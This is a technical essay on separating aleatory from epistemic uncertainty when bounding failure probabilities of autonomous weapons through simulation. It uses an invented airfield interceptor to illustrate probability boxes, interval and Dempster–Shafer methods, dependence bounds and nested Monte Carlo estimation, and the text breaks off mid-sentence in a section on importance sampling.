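# Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Simulation-Based Failure Bounds for Autonomous Weapons

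## What are aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and why keep them apart?

Engineers distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty when they estimate how often a system will fail. Aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, is variation from trial to trial that would remain even with a full description of the system and its conditions. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, is a lack of knowledge about a fixed fact, which more evidence could reduce. Earthquake engineers and nuclear safety analysts have debated the distinction for decades. The same debate now arises in testing autonomous weapons, because testers can carry out few real firings and rely on simulation for the rest, and a simulation can reproduce chance variation accurately while relying on a false assumption.

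The Pentagon's reissued directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). This includes a weapon whose supervisor can break off an attack, if it can pick and engage a target without that person's input. The definition is nearly the same as the 2012 version, but drops the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. This dispute matters less for estimating failure rates, because the calculation needs only a weapon that can attack without a person approving the target.

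One purpose of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive's glossary counts human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure. A failure probability is a narrower idea, the chance that one use of the system, under stated conditions, ends in a defined failure. The same weapon can have one failure probability for attacking the wrong aircraft in clear daylight and a very different one for losing its target in fog.

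Testers would like to estimate that probability from live trials, meaning tests of the real system in the physical world. But a weapon that fails on average once in 2,000 uses has a more than 98% chance of completing 30 live trials without a failure. So they turn to a simulator, a program that computes what the weapon, its sensors and its surroundings do in one use, then repeats this with fresh random inputs, perhaps a million times. Uncertainty for Engineers' *Uncertainty in engineering simulation*, part of an online textbook, describes such a program as a theory of the system's physics plus a set of parameters. Engineers often have to estimate the parameters from data or expert judgement, so they do not know them exactly.

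### Chance and ignorance in a weapon test

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, attribute aleatory uncertainty to the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty to the observer. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) illustrate the difference with the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The planners' uncertainty about whether bin Laden was inside was epistemic, because the answer was already fixed and they did not know it. Their uncertainty about whether the raid would succeed was mostly aleatory, because the outcome depended mostly on chance. Fox and Ulkumen add that the two kinds can occur together, and they usually do in a weapon's sensors.

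An infrared camera's pixel values jitter from frame to frame even when the scene is still, and this noise is aleatory. The same camera may also read two degrees too warm because it was miscalibrated at the factory. That error is identical in every frame, and an hour on a test bench would reveal it, so the tester's uncertainty about it before that test is epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) classifies detector noise and miscalibration in the same way, and warns that collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce problems like miscalibration.

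Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are easier to confuse in target recognition. The software's score varies between encounters because aircraft appear at different angles and distances, and this variation is aleatory. Whether the software can tell an air ambulance from a large drone in images taken from below is a fixed fact about the software. If nobody has collected such images, that fact is unknown and the uncertainty is epistemic. Running the simulator for longer on the existing images will not reduce it.

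Weather models can carry epistemic uncertainty about an aleatory process. Li and colleagues use wind as their example. The wind is aleatory, but engineers model it from a historical record, so the model carries epistemic uncertainty that shrinks as the record grows. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) makes the general point that further data can improve the estimate of a distribution without reducing the variability itself.

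### The interceptor example

Our example is an invented weapon, an autonomous interceptor that defends an airfield by flying into hostile drones. Counter-drone weapons are topical. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reissued a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's slow approval of these weapons.

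The failure of interest is that the interceptor attacks a protected aircraft, and the stated condition is that such an aircraft has come within its reach. In each encounter the software computes a recognition margin *Z*. If *Z* is above 0, the interceptor holds off. If *Z* falls below 0, it attacks. The margin varies with noise, angle and distance, and it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation 1 and mean *m*. The failure probability is therefore

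$$p(m) = P(Z<0) = \Phi(-m),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, that is, the share of the bell curve lying below a given point. Structural engineers use the same formula. In Li and colleagues' version the margin is a structure's strength minus the load on it, with means of 50 and 20 and standard deviations of 10 and 4, and the chance that load exceeds strength comes to 2.67 in 1,000.

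All the aleatory uncertainty about the interceptor is in the bell curve. The epistemic uncertainty is about *m*. Every copy of the weapon runs the same software on the same model of camera, so *m* is one number, but the testers have established only that it lies between 3 and 4. At *m* = 4 the failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000, and at *m* = 3 it is 1.35 in 1,000. Those two figures are the ends of the failure interval, the lowest and highest failure probabilities compatible with what the testers know. They differ by a factor of about 43, because a small shift of a bell curve changes its far tail a great deal. (When the shape of the curve is in doubt as well as its mean, analysts can draw a probability box, a pair of cumulative curves that enclose the unknown true one.)

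Running more simulations does not narrow the interval. A million simulated encounters at *m* = 3.5 would produce about 230 wrong attacks, enough to estimate Φ(−3.5) quite well, but the testers would know no more about *m* than before.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose that the authorities will accept at most 5 wrong attacks in 10,000 encounters. An analyst who wants a single number to compare with that limit may treat every value of *m* between 3 and 4 as equally likely and average:

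$$\int_3^4 \Phi(-m)\,dm = [\varphi(3)-3\Phi(-3)]-[\varphi(4)-4\Phi(-4)] \approx 0.000382-0.000007 = 0.000375.$$

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. The answer, about 3.75 in 10,000, meets the limit, but the upper end of the failure interval, 13.5 in 10,000, is nearly three times the limit.

| Mean margin *m* | Failure probability | Expected wrong attacks in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 in 1,000 | 13.5 |
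| 3.29 | 5 in 10,000 (the assumed limit) | 5 |
| 3.5 | 2.3 in 10,000 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 0.3 |

The analyst assumed that all values of *m* were equally likely, with no evidence for it. Beer, Ferson and Kreinovich (2012), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Engineering Analyses*, object to the same step in the case of a floor beam that must not bend beyond a strict maximum. The engineer knows only bounds on the load. A uniform distribution over those bounds gives an average deflection, but the engineer needs the largest one, and a different distribution would give a different answer. The interceptor's result also depends on the choice of distribution. A second analyst with the same evidence might assume a uniform distribution over the failure probability itself instead of over *m*. The average is then the midpoint of the interval, 6.9 in 10,000, and the weapon fails the test it passed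 under the first analyst's assumption.

Even if the uniform distribution were well founded, the average would mislead anyone who buys more than one interceptor. Suppose a fleet meets protected aircraft 10,000 times. If each encounter carried an independent 3.75 in 10,000 chance of a wrong attack, only about one such fleet in 190 would make ten or more. But the interceptors are copies that share one *m*. If *m* is 3, every copy has the high rate, with no better copies to offset it. The expected number of wrong attacks is then 13.5, and the chance of ten or more is about 86 percent. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gives this as a main reason to care about the distinction, because epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and an analyst who mislabels it may miss the dependence.

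The effect is easy to measure. Write *N* for the number of wrong attacks in the 10,000 encounters, and keep the uniform distribution over *m* for the sake of argument. The law of total variance, which Haußmann and colleagues use to separate the two kinds, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = E[\mathrm{Var}(N\mid m)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[N\mid m]) \approx 3.7 + 12.6.$$

The 3.7 comes from chance within a fleet whose *m* is fixed, and the 12.6 comes from not knowing *m*. The standard deviation of *N* is about 4, but it would be less than 2 if encounters were independent. The chance part grows in proportion to the number of encounters, and the ignorance part grows with the square of that number. The two parts are equal at about 3,000 encounters, and the ignorance part is larger beyond that.

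For a single encounter, however, the split makes no difference. A person who accepts the uniform distribution should bet as if the probability of a wrong attack were 3.75 in 10,000, regardless of how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from ignorance. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter from a panel's review of methods for earthquake hazard, compares this to betting on a coin toss. The uncertainty is aleatory before the toss and epistemic afterward, while the coin is still covered, but a sensible gambler would make the same bet at either point.

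### Does the distinction depend on the model?

The panel used the coin as part of a broader argument against the distinction, and the argument has merit. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. By that definition, the label depends as much on what the modeller expects to be able to learn as on the world. Haußmann and colleagues observe that a die roll is random in a coarse model but predictable in one that tracks the die's motion closely enough. They exempt quantum events such as radioactive decay, where standard physics rules out any finer model, but few of the things that confuse a weapon's camera are quantum events, so errors that seem random now may later be traced to measurable causes.

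This is a problem for anyone who reports a range of probabilities, because the width of the range can depend on whether an uncertainty is labelled aleatory or epistemic. The panel's example was earthquakes in the eastern United States. One model places them at random across a region, while another attributes them to particular faults whose number and position are unknown. Both give about the same average hazard, but the fault model has far more epistemic uncertainty and so a much wider spread of hazard curves. The panel argued that a decision based on the spread therefore depends on an essentially arbitrary choice. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* reports the same problem with software for predicting fractures, which lets users classify many of the inputs as either kind.

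The interceptor's uncertainty can be relabelled just as easily. Suppose that haze causes part of the variation in *Z*, so that *Z* = *m* + *H* + *R*, where *H* is the effect of haze with standard deviation 0.6 and *R* is everything else with standard deviation 0.8. The variances still add up to 1 (0.36 + 0.64), so this is the same weapon. An analyst who treats haze as chance reports the original interval. A colleague who treats *H* as an unknown constant between −1.2 and 1.2 must allow for a mean margin as low as 1.8, which raises the upper end of the interval to Φ(−1.8/0.8), or about 1.2 in 100. This is nine times the earlier figure, even though both analysts have the same facts about the weapon.

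The choice of label is practical. It depends on what further evidence could change, and it usually has a right answer once the decision is clear. Suppose an official must decide in spring whether to issue the interceptor. If haze comes and goes from day to day, the official can't learn from any study what it will be in each future encounter, so haze should be treated as chance. (The crew on the airfield, who can look out of the window before they switch the weapon on, face a different decision and can treat haze as known.) If haze is instead a lasting feature of the region where the weapon will serve, and nobody has measured it, then it is a single unknown fact shared by all the encounters. In that case the wider interval is correct, and a few weeks of measurement would shrink it. PNNL, a US national laboratory, mentions a rougher test from nuclear safety work, which is that an ambiguous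 label is unimportant if it doesn't affect what decision makers learn from the study.

Machine-learning researchers are having the same dispute. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports that Bickford Smith and colleagues found the two terms too few to cover the several things researchers mean by them, while Sale and colleagues defended the distinction as relative to a stated modelling setup. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* itself argues that calling uncertainty "reducible" is incomplete without naming the resource that would reduce it. In one of its experiments, very small neural networks were more uncertain about a classification task than the true odds warranted. More data did not reduce the excess, so an analyst would have attributed it to noise, but larger networks removed it.

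*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a related point, that more data from the same source may not reduce epistemic uncertainty. In its construction, all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, a single hidden fact determines every label. No amount of data from the first region reveals that fact, but one observation from the second does. Similarly, ten thousand images of air ambulances over desert may leave testers unsure how the software handles one over snow. That uncertainty is still epistemic, but reducing it requires evidence from different conditions, so a tester who writes "more data needed" also has to specify which conditions to test.

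Some authors would put such cases in a separate category. *Position* (2026) adds uncertainty about the domain of use to the usual two types, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds uncertainty about whether the analyst's variables and class of model are adequate. Both additions can count as epistemic under the definition above, since each concerns a fact that somebody could in principle find out, though perhaps not by the tester's planned methods.

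The earthquake panel concluded that decision makers can ignore the split and decide on the average alone only if the average will stay the same over the life of the project, for instance because little new evidence is expected. If the average may move, the decision should allow for that, since rebuilding after the estimate worsens costs far more than an improved estimate saves. The interceptor is clearly such a case, because an official who fields it at 3.75 in 10,000 will learn more about *m* from every encounter. If *m* is 3, the official will learn this through wrong attacks on protected aircraft, and a recall of the whole fleet will follow.

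## How can a failure probability be written as a range?

The interceptor's failure interval came from trying every mean margin *m* between 3 and 4 and keeping the lowest and highest results. Imprecise probability, the general name for methods that describe uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of one, extends this to any event and any kind of partial knowledge. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of all distributions compatible with what the testers know. For an event *A*, the lower and upper probabilities are

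$$\underline{P}(A)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{M}}P(A),\qquad \overline{P}(A)=\max_{P\in\mathcal{M}}P(A).$$

When *A* is the failure, these are the two ends of the failure interval. The upper probability of an event always equals 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. A wrong attack by the interceptor has an upper probability of 0.00135, so holding off has a lower probability of 0.99865. The wrong attack has a lower probability of 0.00003, so the two lower probabilities add up to about 0.0013 less than 1. The testers don't know enough to assign this remaining probability to either outcome, but a single distribution has to divide all of it between the two.

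### Probability boxes

An analyst who works out lower and upper probabilities for every threshold of the margin, and not only for zero, ends up with a probability box, or p-box. Tindemans and Strbac (2013), in *Robust estimation of risks from small samples*, define it for use on problems such as blackouts in electricity grids. If *F*(*z*) is the chance that the margin is at most *z*, the box contains every non-decreasing curve *F* with

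$$\underline{F}(z)\le F(z)\le\overline{F}(z)\quad\text{for every }z,$$

and it expresses no preference among those curves.

The interceptor's box is drawn with the margin on the horizontal axis and the cumulative probability on the vertical axis. Its bounds are two identical S-shaped curves, one for *m* = 3 and the other, one unit to the right, for *m* = 4. The left-hand curve rises earlier, so it is the upper bound. A vertical line at zero crosses the lower curve at 3.2 in 100,000 and the upper curve at 1.35 in 1,000, which gives the failure interval. A horizontal line gives a range of margins. At a height of 1 in 1,000, the range is −0.09 to 0.91, so the margin that one encounter in 1,000 falls below could be negative or positive.

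The same two bounding curves can mean different things, depending on which curves between them count as candidates. In a parametric p-box, the analyst knows the distribution's family but has only bounds on its parameters. The interceptor's box is parametric because every candidate is a normal curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean between 3 and 4. Schöbi and Sudret (2017), in *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)*, prefer parametric boxes because they clearly separate aleatory uncertainty, represented by the family, from epistemic uncertainty, represented by the intervals on its parameters. A free p-box admits any non-decreasing curve between the bounds, even one made of jumps and flat stretches. An analyst can turn a parametric box into a free one by keeping only the outer curves. According to Uncertainty for Engineers' *Imprecise probabilistic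 models of uncertainty*, this loses the information about the family and is hard to reverse.

For the interceptor's wrong attacks the loss makes no difference, since the bounds at zero stay where they were. It does make a difference if the testers also ask about near misses, meaning margins between 0 and 1. Normal curves put their probability between 1.3 in 1,000 and 2.1 in 100. For a free box, Tindemans and Strbac's formula subtracts the bounds crosswise:

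$$\overline{P}=\overline{F}(1)-\underline{F}(0),\qquad \underline{P}=\max\big(\underline{F}(1)-\overline{F}(0),\,0\big).$$

The result is 0 to 2.3 in 100. Zero is possible because a staircase, unlike a normal curve, can touch the upper bound at a margin of 0 and then stay flat until it meets the lower bound at 1.

The edges of this free box are still normal curves. If the testers instead know the mean (between 3 and 4) and the standard deviation (1) but not the shape of the curve, Cantelli's inequality caps the failure probability at 1/(1 + 3²), or 10 in 100. The extreme case is a margin of about 3.33 in nine encounters out of ten and just below zero in the tenth, which has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If an analyst could rule out curves with two peaks, the cap would fall to about 4.4 in 100.

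| What the testers know about the margin | Wrong attack (margin below 0) | Near miss (margin 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1, mean between 3 and 4 | 3.2 in 100,000 to 1.35 in 1,000 | 1.3 in 1,000 to 2.1 in 100 |
| Any curve between the two outer normal curves | 3.2 in 100,000 to 1.35 in 1,000 | 0 to 2.3 in 100 |
| Mean between 3 and 4, standard deviation 1, shape unknown | 0 to 10 in 100 | 0 to 20 in 100 |

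Dropping the assumption of a bell curve raises the upper end of the interval for the failure probability by a factor of 74. The whole range of *m* accounts for a factor of only 43, so the assumed shape matters more than the parameter the testers were worried about.

### Three other ways to write the range

Interval analysis requires the fewest assumptions. The analyst gives each input a lowest and a highest value and works out the lowest and highest output, without assigning any probabilities. For the margin in a single encounter, this would show only that a wrong attack is possible. It is more useful for a parameter such as *m*, because the output can then be a failure probability.

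The arithmetic needs care even in small problems. In 2002, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, sponsored a workshop at which researchers calculated the range of (*a* + *b*)*ᵃ*, with *a* between 0.1 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 1. *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop*, by Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues, reports that almost everyone who answered got a range of 0.692 to 2. Two papers evaluated the expression only at the corners of the input ranges, so they missed the true minimum at *a* ≈ 0.37 and gave 0.79 as the lower end. Textbook interval arithmetic gives 0.1, which is too low, because it treats the two appearances of *a* as separate unknowns.

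A Dempster–Shafer structure assigns probability to whole intervals and leaves open where in each interval it falls. Suppose a bench study puts *m* between 3.5 and 4, and the testers think there is a 70% chance the study was sound. If it was not, they know only that *m* is between 3 and 4. The interceptor meets the assumed limit of 5 wrong attacks in 10,000 if *m* is at least 3.29. The "belief" that it meets the limit is the total weight of the intervals entirely above 3.29, which is 0.7. The "plausibility" is the total weight of the intervals that extend above 3.29, even partly, which is 1. The testers can report that the probability of meeting the limit is between 0.7 and 1 without saying how the remaining 0.3 is spread between 3 and 4.

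Second-order probability requires the strongest assumption and gives the most detailed output. The analyst assigns a probability distribution to *m*, which produces a distribution for the failure probability. If all values of *m* from 3 to 4 are equally likely, there is a 90% chance that the failure probability lies between 3.9 in 100,000 and 1.14 in 1,000, and a 71% chance that the weapon meets the limit. If the analyst instead assumes that all failure probabilities over the same range are equally likely, the chance of meeting the limit drops to 36%.

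### When two failures may share a cause

Suppose the designers add a radio receiver that listens for the identification signal most aircraft transmit. The interceptor now attacks a protected aircraft only if both the camera software and the receiver fail. Call their failure probabilities *a* and *b*. If nobody knows how the two failures are related, all that follows is

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both fail})\;\le\;\min(a,\,b).$$

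These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because a joint failure cannot be more common than the rarer of the two failures. The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one component fails, which is *a* + *b* minus the chance that both fail, cannot exceed 1.

With *a* = 0.00135, the upper end of the interceptor's interval, and *b* = 0.02, independent failures would both occur in 2.7 of every 100,000 encounters, far inside the limit. Under the Fréchet bounds, the probability that both occur could be anywhere from 0 to 1.35 in 1,000. The upper end is 50 times the independent figure and the same as it was before the designers added the receiver. This worst case is plausible because an aircraft that has lost electrical power may fly without lights and without an identification signal, so the same fault could defeat both checks.

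Unknown dependence raises the upper bound much less when either failure alone is enough to cause harm. The chance of at least one failure is then at most *a* + *b* = 0.02135, compared with 0.02132 under independence. Testers therefore need evidence about shared causes mainly where the safety case relies on a backup.

An unknown input may also depend on a random one. Roy and Balch (2012), in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, use the function (*X* + *Y* − 1)², where *X* is random and uniform between 0 and 1, and *Y* is known only to lie in the same range. If *Y* is a fixed constant, the chance that the result is at most 0.04 lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If *Y* may vary with *X* in some unknown way, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. The interceptor's *m* belongs to the first case because all copies are assumed to share one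 value, but testers ought to check that assumption.

The word "independent" becomes ambiguous when probabilities are imprecise. Ferson and colleagues describe four versions of independence that matter for risk analysis. They are equivalent for exact probabilities but can give different ranges for imprecise ones.

### Should ignorance have a distribution?

Scott Ferson, William Oberkampf and Christopher Roy are engineers and risk analysts who favour intervals and p-boxes. They object to assigning a probability distribution to a quantity when only its bounds are known, as Beer and colleagues did with the floor beam, because the result then understates the uncertainty. Roy and Balch write that "an interval has no traditional probabilistic equivalent."

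Roy and Balch compared a uniform distribution with an interval on a simulated supersonic nozzle that had to deliver 2,600 newtons of thrust with 95% confidence. The gas pressure varied randomly from run to run. The effective radius of the exit was fixed but unknown, between 16 and 20 millimetres, depending on whether the flow along the wall was smooth or turbulent. With a uniform distribution over the radius, the nozzle exceeded 2,688.8 newtons with 95% confidence. Using an interval instead turned that figure into a range from 2,647.6 to 2,714.4 newtons. Only the lower figure is guaranteed, so the uniform distribution overstated the dependable thrust by about 41 newtons.

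That is a fair measure of how strong an assumption the uniform distribution is, but it does not prove the assumption wrong. Any distribution over the radius would have produced a figure inside the interval. Both figures also exceed 2,600 newtons, so the choice of method did not affect the conclusion at this stage.

Bayesian statisticians treat probability as a degree of belief, so they apply it to fixed facts as well as to chance. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that "the only logical way to represent uncertainty is via probability." Before the Sandia workshop, O'Hagan wrote that he did not believe anyone in a real situation could know only that a parameter lies in an interval. This is a serious objection in the interceptor example. Testers who settle on 3 to 4 for *m* presumably have reasons, and those reasons are unlikely to make 3.01 as credible as 3.5 and 2.99 impossible. The interval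 leaves out whatever the testers know about which values within it are more credible.

The endpoints are also judgments. Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin argued at the workshop that the ends of an interval may not be hard limits. If the testers lower their minimum for *m* from 3 to 2.8, the upper failure probability nearly doubles, from 13.5 to 25.6 in 10,000.

Ferson and colleagues reply with cases where the evidence seems to give an interval and nothing more. If an inspector finds a part working in March and broken in June, it failed sometime between the two inspections. If a laboratory reports that a chemical is below its detection limit, the concentration is between zero and that limit. Ferson and colleagues also criticize analysts who insist that an engineer who says "I don't know" must know more than that. They concede that limits from measurement may not be absolute.

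Bayesians also accept that the evidence leaves many distributions open. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) point out that an expert usually makes only a few statements, such as a median and some percentiles, and that many distributions fit them. The usual practice is to pick a convenient curve, which forces the expert's beliefs into that shape and ignores the alternatives. The two camps disagree about whether to weight the possible distributions or report the extremes. Raices Cruz, Troffaes and Sahlin take a middle position in *A suggestion for the quantification of precise and bounded probability*, where a risk assessor may express epistemic uncertainty as either an exact probability or a bounded one.

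Interval methods also do not remove disagreement between analysts. At the Sandia workshop, four teams calculated bounds on the average output in a problem where each input had a single description, so nobody had to merge conflicting sources. Three teams put the upper bound at 3.7, 4.1 and 4.4, while the fourth put it at 1.1. Ferson and colleagues could not fully explain the differences.

For the interceptor, the better choice depends on where the numbers 3 and 4 came from. If they are tolerances that the manufacturer has checked on every camera, the interval is better, because a uniform distribution would add an assumption that the checks don't support. If they are an engineer's guess, the endpoints are as doubtful as a distribution would be, and the testers should show how the answer changes when the endpoints change.

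### Bounds that answer a different question

A band of curves on a chart can be mistaken for a range of failure probabilities. *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties* (Jyrkama and Pandey, 2015), a Canadian Nuclear Society conference paper, gives an example from reactor piping. A pipe leaks when a crack starts and then grows through a wall 40 millimetres thick. The starting time and growth rate are both random, but the example treats their distributions as fully known. The probability of a leak within 60 years is therefore a single number, 0.96, and its only uncertainty comes from the finite number of simulation runs.

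Analysts often run such models in two stages, fixing some inputs and simulating the rest, then repeating with new fixed values. Jyrkama and Pandey got widely spread curves when they fixed the starting time in each round, and a narrow spread when they fixed the growth rate instead. The average curve was the same both times, apart from sampling error. The spread therefore shows which input the leak time is most sensitive to, and presenting it as a confidence range for the leak probability would be a mistake. They accept the two-stage method where the parameters of a distribution are themselves uncertain, for example when too few cracks have been measured to determine its shape.

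The argument depends on the inputs varying randomly from pipe to pipe. If every pipe came from the same batch of steel and shared one unknown growth rate, the spread would be a real range of failure probabilities. The same issue arose with the interceptor's haze.

### Poor data and false confidence

The strongest practical evidence against putting distributions over fixed facts comes from satellites. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examine how operators decide whether to move a satellite out of the way of another object. Tracking data give an estimated miss distance with some error. The standard method spreads a normal distribution around the estimate and computes how much of it falls within *R*, the combined radius of the two objects. If the error has standard deviation *S* in each direction and the best estimate is a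 direct hit, the computed probability of collision is

$$1-e^{-R^2/(2S^2)}.$$

When *S* equals *R*, the computed collision probability is 39%. When *S* is ten times *R*, it is 0.5%, so the operator computes a 99.5% chance of safety even though the best estimate is a head-on collision. For any other estimate, the computed probability is even lower. Poorer tracking can therefore make satellites look safer, which engineers call probability dilution. Errors of this size are normal, because satellites are metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

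A low alarm threshold does not solve the problem. One NASA group treats a computed probability above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this rule would detect 91% of real head-on collisions when *S* is ten times *R* and 65% when *S* is twenty times *R*. When *S* is more than about 34 times *R*, it would detect none, because no tracking result could raise the computed probability above the threshold. Their calculation assumes equal errors in both directions, which real encounters never have.

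They also prove a general theorem about almost any method that turns data into a smooth probability distribution over an unknown constant. For any level of belief and any frequency short of 100%, there is some false statement about the constant to which the method will give at least that much belief at least that often. They prove this by drawing a region around the true value so small that the distribution puts hardly any probability inside it. The statement that the value lies outside this region is false, yet it receives nearly all the probability.

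This is easy to overstate, since many of the affected statements interest no one. Balch and colleagues say that analysts must check case by case whether a given statement matters. The statement "the satellites will miss" clearly matters.

A Bayesian can still defend the satellite calculation. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) identifies it as a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior, which treats every true position as equally likely before the tracking data arrive. If real encounters are spread out that way, the computed probability correctly gives the share of similar encounters that end in collision, which is low because space is mostly empty. But an operator also needs the method to warn of a coming collision, and it is very unreliable at this.

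Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position, extending four standard deviations in every direction, and acting whenever the two regions overlap. Each region contains the true position about 99.9% of the time. The Fréchet bounds imply that both do so at least 99.8% of the time, however the tracking errors are related. If the errors are normal and unbiased, the collision rate under this rule is at most 0.227%. Poor tracking enlarges the regions and causes more alarms, so the operator must use more fuel or do more tracking.

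Dilution can also affect the interceptor. The values of *m* that break the limit run from 3 to 3.29, a small bounded region like the collision zone. Suppose the testers realise they had no grounds for the maximum of 4 and raise it to 8. With a uniform distribution over *m*, the average failure probability falls from 3.75 to 0.76 in 10,000, though the testers have no new evidence that the weapon is safe. The upper end of the failure interval stays at 13.5 in 10,000. If they instead doubt the minimum and widen the range to 2 to 4, the average rises to 42 in 10,000 and the upper end to 2.3 in 100. The average is therefore misleadingly reassuring when the added values of *m* are safe ones, and testers have the least reason to look for ignorance on that side.

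## How are the bounds computed when failures are rare?

The interceptor's failure interval has so far come from a formula, Φ(−*m*). A real simulator has no such formula, so testers must run it many times and count the failures, repeating this for each value of the unknown facts they want to consider.

The usual procedure is nested Monte Carlo, which samples in two loops, with unknown facts varied in the outer loop and random variation in the inner loop. For the interceptor it has four steps:

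1. Pick a value of *m* between 3 and 4 and hold it fixed.
2. Simulate *N* encounters, drawing new noise, angles and distances each time, and count the wrong attacks.
3. Repeat with other values of *m*.
4. Report the smallest and largest failure rates.

If the *j*-th value of *m* produces *k<sub>j</sub>* wrong attacks, the estimated ends of the failure interval are

$$\hat{\underline{p}}=\min_j \frac{k_j}{N},\qquad \hat{\overline{p}}=\max_j \frac{k_j}{N}.$$

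Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes many runs. With *N* runs and a failure rate of *p*, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 1/√(*Np*), so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100/*p* runs. At *m* = 4, where *p* is 3.2 in 100,000, that is 3.2 million runs. Repeating this for 50 values of *m* requires about 160 million runs, which would take a single processor five years at one second per run.

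Most of that effort goes into the lower end of the interval, which is less important. An official who wants to know whether the failure probability could exceed 5 in 10,000 needs a good estimate at *m* = 3, and 74,000 runs provide one. Using 74,000 runs at each of fifty values takes 3.7 million runs. The estimate of the lower end would then be crude, since 74,000 runs at *m* = 4 produce only two or three wrong attacks, but an error there can't change whether the weapon meets the limit.

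### Two errors in opposite directions

Random outer samples tend to miss the worst case, which makes the interval too narrow. The problem is minor with one unknown. Suppose instead that *m* depends on ten unknown facts about the camera and software, each of which may lower it from 4 by up to 0.1. The true range of *m* is still 3 to 4, but *m* reaches 3 only if all ten facts are at their worst. A random sample has a 1 in 10 billion chance of falling in the worst tenth of every one of the ten ranges.

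Most samples land near *m* = 3.5, because bad values of some facts offset good values of others. *Black-box propagation of failure probabilities under epistemic uncertainty* (De Angelis, Ferson and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a simple sum of unknowns. With fifty random samples, the largest failure probability found is typically about 4.8 in 10,000, while the true maximum is 13.5 in 10,000. Even if the inner loop is perfectly accurate, there is a 60% chance that none of the fifty exceeds the limit of 5 in 10,000, and the testers would then pass a weapon that might not meet that limit.

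Noise in the inner loop has the opposite effect. Troffaes (2018), in *Imprecise Monte Carlo simulation and iterative importance sampling*, proves that the smallest of a set of noisy estimates is, on average, at or below the true minimum. With the signs reversed, the largest is at or above the true maximum. The reason is that the largest estimate can't be smaller than the estimate at the true worst point, which is correct on average. Suppose the failure probability were 13.5 in 10,000 at all fifty values, and each estimate had an independent 10% error. The reported interval would run from about 10.5 to 16.5 in 10,000, although the true one has no width at all. (The textbook page Uncertainty for Engineers' *Reliability analysis with probability boxes* gives a negative bias for both ends, which is right only for the lower one.)

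The two errors do not reliably cancel. Adding inner runs reduces only the noise, so a tester who keeps the same fifty outer samples may get a narrower interval that still misses the worst case.

Testers can check for the noise error by rerunning the apparent worst case with fresh random numbers. The new estimate is on average at or below the true maximum, because the apparent worst case may not be the real one. The original and new estimates therefore bracket the true maximum on average, though Troffaes leaves open whether the new estimate always converges to it.

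Testers can sometimes avoid the noise error by using the same random numbers for every value of *m*. Lowering the interceptor's *m* can then turn a correct hold-off into a wrong attack but never the reverse, so *m* = 3 always has the highest count. Troffaes proves that the bias disappears when the same value gives the worst result for every set of random numbers.

### Searching for the worst case

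The direct remedy for missed corners is to replace random outer samples with an optimiser, which selects the next values to try based on the results so far. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues applied this to a building's foundation on soil of uncertain strength in *A practical framework for failure probability assessment under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* (2026). With every distribution fully specified, a million simulated cases gave a failure probability of 3.9%. They then let four parameters of the soil distributions vary within intervals and searched those intervals with a particle swarm, a group of trial points that move toward the best values found so far. The resulting failure probability ranged from 0.28% to 22%.

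The result is valid only if the optimiser finds the true minimum and maximum. Crespo, Giesy and Kenny warn in *A Unifying Framework to Uncertainty Quantification of Polynomial Systems* that an optimiser stuck at a local optimum gives too narrow a range, just as sparse outer sampling does. Inner-loop noise makes this more likely by creating false peaks. For the interceptor with ten unknowns, the search is easy because *m* moves in a known direction as each unknown increases. This is not guaranteed for recognition software, which might, for example, perform worse in moderate haze than in either clear air or thick haze.

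### Using the same runs for every unknown value

Importance sampling reduces the cost of the inner loop by making failures common and then correcting for it. Testers draw inputs from a substitute distribution *h* that produces many failures, and weight each failure by how likely its inputs are under the real distribution compared with *h*:

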